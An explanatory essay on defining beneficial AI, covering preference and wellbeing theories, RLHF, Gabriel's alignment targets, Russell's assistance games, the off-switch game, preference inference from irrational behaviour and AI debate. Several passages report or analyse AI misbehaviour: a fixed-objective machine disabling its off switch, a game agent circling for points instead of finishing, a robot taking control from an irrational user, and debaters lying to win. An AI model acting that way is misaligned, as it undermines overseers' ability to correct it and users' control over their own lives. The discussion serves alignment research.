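# What "beneficial" means for AI when it depends on facts about people

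## What "beneficial" depends on

Researchers and companies use "beneficial AI" to mean artificial intelligence that does people good, as opposed to merely capable AI. Engineers can build a system that pursues a goal, but which goal would do people good depends on questions outside engineering: what people want, what makes a life go well, how reliably people choose, and what to do when one person gains at another's expense. Psychologists, economists and philosophers worked on these questions long before chatbots existed, and they still disagree about many of them.

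Suppose a user asks a chatbot at eleven at night to help them quit their job before midnight. They have just argued with their manager and have no other job to go to, but they have turned up for every shift for two years. A chatbot whose only rule is "do what is good for this person" cannot yet decide how to respond. It could draft the letter, suggest waiting until morning, or ask what happened. Each could be good for the user, depending on what they want, what would improve their life, and how far to trust a message typed in anger. The chatbot also has little information to go on. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of the published rules for its models, acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

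### What the user wants

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person chooses or does. The user has gone to work for two years, which suggests that they would rather have this job than none. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked, and tonight the user reports the opposite. An idealised preference is what the person would prefer if they were better informed and reasoning well, for example after a night's sleep and a look at the notice clause in the contract. Nobody can observe an idealised preference, so anyone who appeals to one has to work it out by deciding which facts the person would have and how calm they would be.

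The philosopher Roger Crisp explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that economists came to rely on revealed preferences because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's. Economists therefore began to treat a person's wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal, and to represent those preferences with numbers.

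The number is called utility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the term to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 moved the measure of value from something external, usually money, to something internal to the person. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form. They proved that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the option with the highest average, weighting each possible outcome's number by its probability.

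For the user deciding whether to quit, we can set the value of a better job at 10 and the value of a long spell out of work at 0. If the user would be indifferent between staying and a gamble with a 40% chance of the better job and a 60% chance of the long spell out of work, then staying is worth 4, because 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Quitting is better than staying if the real chance of finding the better job is 60%, which gives an expected utility of 6, but worse if the chance is 25%, which gives 2.5. The values 10 and 0 are arbitrary, but once they are set, the 4 follows from the user's own attitude to the gamble. The proof doesn't imply that utility measures pleasure, or that the underlying preferences are sensible or decent.

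### What would be good for the user

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following a classification Derek Parfit published in 1984.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, the chatbot should ask how miserable the job is and how miserable unemployment would be. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so a job that provided these things might be worth keeping even for someone who disliked it. Philosophers still disagree about which family of theories is right.

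Desire theories come closest to the economist's picture, but they have trouble with people who don't understand their options. Crisp gives the case of an orphan, trained as a monk since early childhood, who turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, and he might have been better off outside. A user who has only ever had one employer is in a similar but milder position. Such cases lead desire theorists to appeal to informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. But Crisp adds that, on such a theory, satisfying a desire can benefit a person only if they actually have it. If a fully informed version of the user would want to stay in the job but the real user doesn't, keeping the user there doesn't satisfy any desire the user has. Someone who still thinks staying would be good for the user is now relying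 on an objective list theory.

### What the chatbot learns from

Developers rarely write any of this down as a theory for a chatbot. They have mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The company has people called annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers annotators tend to pick. In further training, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot is adjusted towards answers that score highly.

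The middle step needs an assumption about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one, called Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, a person picks better options more often than worse ones, with odds that depend on how much better they are. In its simplest form, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that an annotator picks the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training works backwards from the annotators' picks to the scores that would best explain them.

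For the user who wants to quit, an annotator might see one answer with a polished resignation letter and another that offers a draft but first asks whether the user has anything lined up. The annotator's pick is a stated preference about somebody else's life, made by someone who will not be out of work next week. The pick also leaves out the annotator's reasons. One annotator may choose the letter because it reads well and another because adults should run their own affairs, but the reward model receives the same data from both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them.

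Training no longer relies on RLHF alone. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had published a new "constitution", a document about Claude's values and behaviour. In Anthropic's method, a model also uses principles from such a document to criticise and revise its own answers during training, though somebody still has to decide what those principles are.

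### Six things an AI could be aligned with

"Beneficial AI" became a stated aim of the field through two public documents. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). More than 8,000 people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. They called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Two years later, researchers at a conference in Asilomar agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first of these *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research, and the tenth requires highly autonomous systems to align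 with "human values". What we want is different from what we value, and the second principle lists the choice of values among the questions that still need research.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up that ambiguity in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He compared the Asilomar wording with other researchers' references to desires and intentions, pointed out that these can differ, and distinguished six possible targets for alignment. How an AI should respond to the user who wants to quit depends on which target it is aligned with.

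An AI that follows instructions writes the letter the user asks for, with tonight's date, and sends it if it has access to the user's email. Gabriel worries that such an AI would take instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. More recently, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race.

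Expressed intentions are a better guide. The user presumably intends to leave the job and still get the last month's pay and a usable reference, so the chatbot writes a civil letter that gives proper notice. To do that, it needs a lot of knowledge about workplaces that the user didn't supply. It would also act on an intention based on a mistake, such as the false belief that a friend's firm is hiring.

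Revealed preferences, by contrast, point towards staying. Russell's proposal for provably beneficial AI relies on them, since his machine starts out unsure what people prefer and learns it from their behaviour. Gabriel objects that many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. Two years of attendance could reflect love of the work, fear of missing the rent, or habit. Behaviour is also informative mainly about situations that people actually meet, and few people resign often enough to show much of a pattern. Gabriel adds a moral objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had little to hope for can become reconciled to it. If the user has put up with a bad employer because they expect nothing better, a system that treats their attendance as contentment puts them at a disadvantage for having low expectations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*,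 a 2024 work that takes up Gabriel's list, reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Gabriel's fourth target is idealised preferences, defined above. The chatbot would work out what the user would ask for with full information, perhaps to resign in three weeks, when a bonus is due. Somebody has to choose how to turn actual preferences into idealised ones, and observation alone cannot settle that choice. Information also doesn't make people kind or prudent. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, and a well-informed user may still want to walk out mid-shift to hurt the manager.

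If the target is the user's interests, the chatbot does what is objectively best for the user, considering such things as health, security, relationships and self-worth. It might withhold the letter, or it might write it because Gabriel also counts autonomy as a good. He sees much to like in this target because people agree more about the ingredients of wellbeing than about what it is rational to want, and because an AI that served interests would not help anyone harm themselves. It falls short because people aren't always entitled to what is in their interest, and because other people have interests too, including whoever has to cover tomorrow's shift.

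The remaining target is values, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. In a society that accepted John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm others, the chatbot would probably write the letter. A society that gave more weight to duties towards family and workmates might want the chatbot to raise those duties first. Gabriel favours this target because moral principles can combine the others, for instance by letting the user direct the AI within fixed limits. But someone must choose the principles, and he argues for finding a fair way to choose them rather than searching for the true morality. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his notion of values is too vague to work with, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means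 to something else. With that definition, the chatbot could at least ask the user what they look for in a job, apart from what it gets them.

Companies have not picked one of the six targets. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. In an example close to the case here, a user needs to fix some code or their boss will fire them, and Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". Anthropic asks Claude to balance these considerations but doesn't specify how to trade one off against another.

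OpenAI gives more weight to instructions. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, since otherwise OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification, and by the same reasoning it would write the resignation letter. The two companies differ less than this suggests, though, because OpenAI also commits itself to optimising answers for user benefit over revenue, which requires some account of what benefits a user.

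### Why facts about people are not enough

More research on people would help with much of this. If psychologists found that nearly everyone who resigns in anger regrets it within a week, an assistant would have a stronger case for suggesting that a user sleep on it. But that advice also assumes that lasting wishes should count for more than passing ones. Similarly, psychologists can report that a user wants to resign, but no measurement of the user can establish the ethical claim that an assistant should help people get what they want.

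Gabriel uses the old distinction between facts and values to make the general point that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself tell us what we ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Asking more people does not solve this problem, since a survey in which nine out of ten respondents said that chatbots should always obey would still only show what people believe.

Having the machine learn its ethics from examples doesn't help either. Someone must choose whose behaviour goes into the data, including whether to leave out cruel and fanatical people. RLHF involves the same kind of choice. Annotators asked to pick the more helpful answer might choose the letter, but they might choose differently if the company asked which answer the user would be glad of in a year. The two questions could yield different reward models, and choosing between the questions is an ethical decision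 even if the company treats it as a detail of the instructions.

Even a complete theory of wellbeing would not settle what a chatbot should do. Crisp points out that such a theory has no direct moral implications. Someone could be certain that staying in the job was best for the user and still believe that nobody, including a chatbot, should interfere.

One might reply that there are no moral facts, only people's attitudes, so facts about attitudes are all a designer needs. Gabriel thinks the existence of moral facts matters less than it seems. In practice an AI can only align with beliefs about value, whether or not anything makes them true, and shared moral beliefs are worth following anyway because they help communities cooperate. This argument is reasonable, but it also assumes an ethical premise, that cooperation is worth having. Most people would accept that premise, but they would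 agree less readily on how much of the user's freedom to give up for cooperation.

A designer who wants the chatbot to do this user good has to find out some things and decide others. What can the designer infer about what the user wants from their behaviour, including two years of attendance and one angry message? What would be good for the user, where that differs from what they want? How should the designer weigh the user's claims alongside those of the colleague on tomorrow's shift, the family that lives on the wage, and everyone else who will ask the same model for something similar?

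## Russell's assistance game: inferring what an imperfect person wants

Russell thinks designers should not try to settle what a user wants before they switch the machine on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. The standard model works for chess, but he argues that outside such games nobody can write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist interference that would stop it from reaching that objective.

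His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of evidence about them is what people do.

Under these principles, the machine has no goals of its own, not even staying switched on. It can only guess what the user wants, and the user's next action could prove that guess wrong. Russell leaves open how such a machine should weigh different people's preferences against one another, and what it should do when a person's preferences change.

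### How the game works

The assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles. Its simplest form has two players, a person and a machine, and both try to maximise the person's payoff. Only the person knows what that payoff is, so the machine starts with a probability for each payoff the person might have and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act. When the machine has to act, it picks the action with the highest average payoff across the possibilities, taking into account anything it could learn by waiting or asking.

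Suppose a household robot doing the shopping has to choose between cake and fruit. It starts with a 50% probability that its owner prefers cake and a 50% probability that they prefer fruit. It also assumes that people choose the dessert they prefer about 73% of the time. When the owner chooses cake, the probability that they prefer it rises to 73%. A second choice of cake raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. If the owner then chose fruit, it would fall back to 88%. The robot then buys cake, unless a mistake would be serious enough to make it worth asking first.

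The updating comes from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the rewards that would explain their behaviour. The assistance game adds a person who knows the machine is there. Russell points out in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that this gives the machine an incentive to ask questions before acting and the person an incentive to teach. To teach the robot, for example, the owner might take cake in front of it when they aren't hungry. A thumbs-up also becomes information about the goal instead of the goal itself, so the machine gains nothing by pressing the button on its own.

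### The off switch

The main safety argument for assistance games concerns the off switch. A machine with the fixed objective of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, a machine considering an action can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the machine off.

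Suppose the assistant can send the resignation letter itself for the user who wants to resign before midnight. By the user's own standards, resigning tonight is worth either +10 or −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that resigning is worth +10.

| What the assistant does | If resigning is worth +10 (60%) | If resigning is worth −10 (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
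| Sends the letter at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits for a rational user | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 6 and sending at once is worth only 2, so the assistant should wait. The gain of 4 comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which the user would stop the assistant and avoid a loss of 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person is rational. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 95% confidence, sending is worth 9 and waiting 9.5, and at 100% the two are equal, so a machine with no doubt about its objective gains nothing from leaving the switch alone.

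The proof assumes that the person presses the switch exactly when the action would be bad for them. To do this, they have to know their own payoff, understand what the machine is about to do, and act on both. An angry user at eleven at night may not manage this. If they would approve the letter whatever it was worth to them, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as sending it without asking. If they answer at random, waiting is worth only 1, so the assistant does better to send it without asking.

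When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, waiting is better than going ahead only if the person's chance of deciding correctly is higher than the machine's confidence in the action. A machine that is 60% sure should defer to someone who is right 70% of the time, but not if it is 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. That seems right, but the same reasoning is harder to accept when the machine has to judge which adults are in no state to decide.

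They also work out the trade-off for a machine whose beliefs about the payoff form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for them, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting pays when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions track what is good for them. It doesn't pay when the machine has a strong expectation and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

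Designers can't avoid this problem by making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the machine can learn about the payoff only through the switch. If it could learn the payoff some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the payoff, and then decide what to do.

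### Why the machine needs a model of error

So whether the machine defers to the user depends on its model of how the user makes mistakes. Russell calls humans "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". A machine that assumed perfect choices would draw wrong conclusions from ordinary mistakes. If someone took cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, for example, it could only conclude that they don't care which they get.

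The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind most training on annotators' picks. The general version includes a number, β, for how reliably a person picks what is better for them:

P(cake) = exp(β × U_cake) / [exp(β × U_cake) + exp(β × U_fruit)]

When β is 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time.

Suppose someone picks cake over fruit 73% of the time. For the formula to give 73%, β × (U_cake − U_fruit) has to equal about 1, which is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27. With β = 1, cake is worth 1 unit more than fruit. With β = 2, it is worth half a unit more. With β = −1, it is worth 1 unit less, and the person tends to pick what is worse for them, as someone might who is trying to give up sugar and keeps failing. Observing ten thousand more choices would give a more exact estimate of the 73%, but it would not help to choose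 between the three readings, because the choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility.

Mistaking β = 1 for β = 2 does little harm by itself. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine with the wrong positive β still ranks every course of action correctly, because the mistake multiplies all the utilities by the same factor. But this requires one β for everything the person does, and people know much more about desserts than about pensions. Suppose someone chooses desserts with β = 2 and pensions with β = 0.5, and picks the better option 73% of the time in both cases. Then the better dessert is worth half a unit more to them than the worse one, and the better pension is worth two units more. A machine that assumed β = 1 throughout would put both differences at one unit, so it would give up the better pension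 for the better dessert plus some small extra.

### Preferences and biases fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing richer behaviour than dessert choices would not settle what an imperfect person wants. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation of that behaviour, as scientists often do, would not settle it either.

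They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. They make the machine's job as easy as possible by supposing it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it only has to work out which reward function and planner produce that behaviour.

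Behaviour alone can't establish what a person wants, because any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns wants into actions. For example, two years of turning up for work are consistent with wanting to be unemployed, if we assume the person is very bad at acting on that want.

To test whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

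- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants to do anything except what they are doing, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs the program for the behaviour plus a line or two. A realistic explanation should be longer, because it has to include details about human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would need a figure for each. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. These examples support the conjecture that the realistic explanation is long, but nobody has proved it.

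A separate step in the argument doesn't rely on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any realistic explanation, and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. This is the β = −1 reading again, applied to a whole life. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation was a very short program, but they would already have to know which explanation was right.

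Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer what a person wants, a machine needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation. They present this as a case of the gap between facts and values. People regularly infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to normative assumptions that people share but did not learn from observation.

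This problem is more serious when the designer needs stronger assumptions. To rule out β = −1, a designer need only assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which few would dispute. But that assumption doesn't help to decide between love of the job, fear about the rent and plain habit, which are the readings that matter to the user who wants to resign. Choosing between them takes much more specific assumptions.

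### Assuming a known bias

Psychologists have documented many biases, so a designer could build one into the machine's model of the person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a familiar example. People offered either $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, they sometimes take the $100.

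Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day would never switch like this, since the extra day would reduce the value by the same percentage whenever it came. A hyperbolic discounter can switch, for example if they value an amount A that arrives in D days at A / (1 + 0.2D). From a month away, the $100 is worth 14.3 to them and the $110 a day later is worth 15.3, so they prefer the $110. When the day comes, the values are 100 and 91.7, so they prefer the $100.

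Owain Evans and colleagues built this bias into reward inference. Their program, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, uses Bayesian updating to infer a person's preferences and biases together. A program that allowed only for random errors would wrongly infer that a person who gives in to temptation every evening wants what they keep choosing, because random errors wouldn't be so consistent.

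Knowing that a person discounts hyperbolically still isn't quite enough to infer what they want. Shah and colleagues distinguish naive discounters, who don't foresee that they will give in, from sophisticated ones, who do and plan around it. A naive dieter walks home past the bakery and buys a cake, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. A machine with the wrong model might infer that the sophisticated dieter dislikes bakeries.

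A person's bias can help the machine infer what they want, if the machine models the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a person near a dangerous hole who could go for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the machine learns nothing about their preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward they prefer, so the machine can tell which one it is.

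A wrong model can do real damage, though. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. A machine that assumed people underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If it instead attributed all of the student's behavior to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

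### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the bias instead of having a designer pick one. They simulated six kinds of people seeking rewards on small grids: a perfect planner, the two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. They also simulated a version of each that chose with Boltzmann noise. For each of the twelve, they trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to learn how that person planned, and used it to infer the rewards the person was after.

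They tried this in two ways. In one, the machine was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, it was given none of the rewards, but the network started as an imitation of a perfect planner and adjusted from there. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

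| Method | All twelve people | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network assumes perfect choice | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network learns the bias, some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network learns the bias, no rewards known | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact planner, no bias learned | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

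On average, learning the person's bias worked better than assuming one. But a neural network only approximates planning, and this reduced performance. For the naive discounter without noise, an exact planner with the wrong model of the person scored 96%, higher than both networks that had learned the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning was smaller than the loss from approximate planning. For the noisy discounter, however, the exact planner did far worse than either network.

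The result most relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument came when the researchers gave the method no known rewards and did not first train its network to imitate a perfect planner. Its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. The method had worked because it started by assuming that people are nearly rational, then corrected that assumption from data. It also assumed that a person has the same bias across similar tasks. The researchers could score its answers only because the people were simulated, since nobody has a list of real people's true rewards to check against.

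### Adding other kinds of evidence

A designer could also use what people say and how they react afterwards, which is roughly how people get to know their friends. Asking the user on Monday whether they still want to resign would help show whether the wish was settled or came from a bad evening.

But it doesn't escape the argument. The machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up knows what the person would do in every situation, which seems to include how they would answer any question. Answers need interpreting too. Someone may say they are glad they resigned because they are, or because they can't bear to admit it was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

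Examining a person's internal decision process might reveal something that their behaviour doesn't, as a game of poker illustrates. Alice has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing as if he has them. She calls. She may want the money and think, given her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite preferences about winning the hand.

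If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That only works if we know what each variable in the code stands for, and the variables in a human brain aren't labeled. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could find out by watching Alice on other occasions, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but they think doing so would rely on many normative assumptions. So extra evidence can help a machine much only if it starts with sensible assumptions about people.

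### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that it may not be. Suppose a machine observes actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. Whatever it observes, we can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the machine's model by as little as we like, but whose preferences are so far from the ones the machine infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

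The invented person is bizarre, however. Their bias applies to exactly the actions in the data and to almost nothing next to them. To exclude such people, Hong and colleagues add a condition on behaviour. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. They can then prove that

expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

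where the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and actual probabilities, and c is larger when different preferences lead to more clearly different behaviour. If researchers halve the error in the model, they halve the ceiling on the error in the preferences.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players handled gravity badly and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads a machine built to assume good flying. The machine's estimate improved as the researchers gave more weight to a model of how these people actually flew, and they saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

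This is encouraging, but the unknown preference was a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer. The theorem also assumes that there is a true model of the person to get closer to, while Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't tell from behaviour alone when we are getting closer. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails, and they warn that anyone relying on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

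Skalse and Abate set a stricter test. They give the machine unlimited data and ask whether it ranks all courses of action correctly, or at least identifies the best one. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice will identify the best one as long as the person picks the best action more often than any other. A machine that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. Almost any model loses both guarantees if it is wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers tend to choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

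The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate count a ranking as wrong if any part of it is out of order, and they expect that a discount rate close to the true one would give a similar ranking. Hong and colleagues measure how far off the machine is, but their bound for a wrong discount rate can be very loose. Suppose a person values each step into the future at 0.95 of the one before, while the machine assumes 0.99. With five possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, the bound on the error in the human model is 800, which is too high to rule anything out.

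Small errors matter most when the machine's decision depends on a threshold, as it does with the off switch. In the resignation example, the assistant that is 60% sure should wait if it estimates that the user decides correctly 62% of the time, but should send the letter without asking if it estimates 58%. A four-point error in its model of the user can therefore determine whether it asks them. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this logic and argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. A user who wanted to keep control would depend on the machine having inferred that preference too.

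## Debate with human judges: what people would want after reflection

A machine that learns only from behaviour has to guess how people go wrong. Researchers could instead ask people what they want. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, consider asking people which actions or outcomes are better, possibly tens of millions of times. Researchers would train a model on the answers, then train an AI system to do well according to that model. RLHF is a method of this kind. Irving and Askell doubted that people's answers would be reliable enough.

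### Why direct questions get poor answers

People answer most direct questions quickly, which lets in biases such as favouritism towards their own group. People may also lack the knowledge a question calls for. To say whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, someone may need to know both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than anyone can do in the time available.

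The wording of a question also matters. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, mentions that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can change depending on whether the question contains the word "morally". In a trust game, where one player hands money to another who decides how much to give back, the right amount to return depends on the community. Researchers could find that amount by asking earlier players how much someone should return, but not by asking how much most people do return.

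Irving and Askell still think that such questions have right answers. The right answer is the one a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases.

Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" to mean what people would want after reflection. In the more modest sense that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, a person reaches it by comparing their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Irving and Askell add unlimited knowledge and time, so what they count as the right answer is an idealised preference. They propose debate as a way to get closer to it than asking people directly would.

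### The debate game

In debate, two AI systems give different answers to the same question and take turns arguing for them. A human judge reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so training pushes both towards whatever the judge finds most convincing. Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing arguments will be the true ones, because a debater who lies gives the opponent something to expose. A judge who only has to follow the arguments, not come up with them, might reach answers they could not have reached alone.

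In one example, an assistant helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge has a feeling about which sounds better but knows little about either. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which looks decisive until the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins. The debate could also have been about the weather. The Alaska debater would object that Bali is too hot, and the Bali debater would reply that this judge prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater could then say that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but would still lose because it is January.

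The judge sees only one of these debates. One can be enough if the debaters are skilled, because a skilled Alaska debater opens with the objection most likely to win, and if it fails, the others would probably have failed too. If the debaters are unskilled, the judge can't conclude this, because there may have been a better objection that nobody raised.

One debater might argue that the user who wants to resign before midnight should send the letter, and the other that the user should wait three weeks, until a bonus is due. The judge then has to consider the bonus, which an annotator comparing two draft replies might never think of. Debate also gives the machine evidence about reasons, which a simple choice between replies doesn't provide. In a 2018 talk, Askell argued that reasons would let a machine learn faster. Once it has learned that people put necessary medicine above mild entertainment,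 nobody has to ask them whether a sick family would prefer medicine or a book.

### People in every role

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore suggested that people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that psychologists could study the judging before AI systems were able to debate. The experimenters would have to know the right answer while the judge did not, and the false answer would have to be plausible. The debaters would also have to be good at lying, because otherwise honesty would look like a winning strategy even when it isn't.

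Debate with human judges had been tried informally. In one game, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog while the judge saw a blank screen. The debaters, one of them lying, marked out areas and described them, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could settle it. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never realised this, and the judge picked the liar. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest debater.

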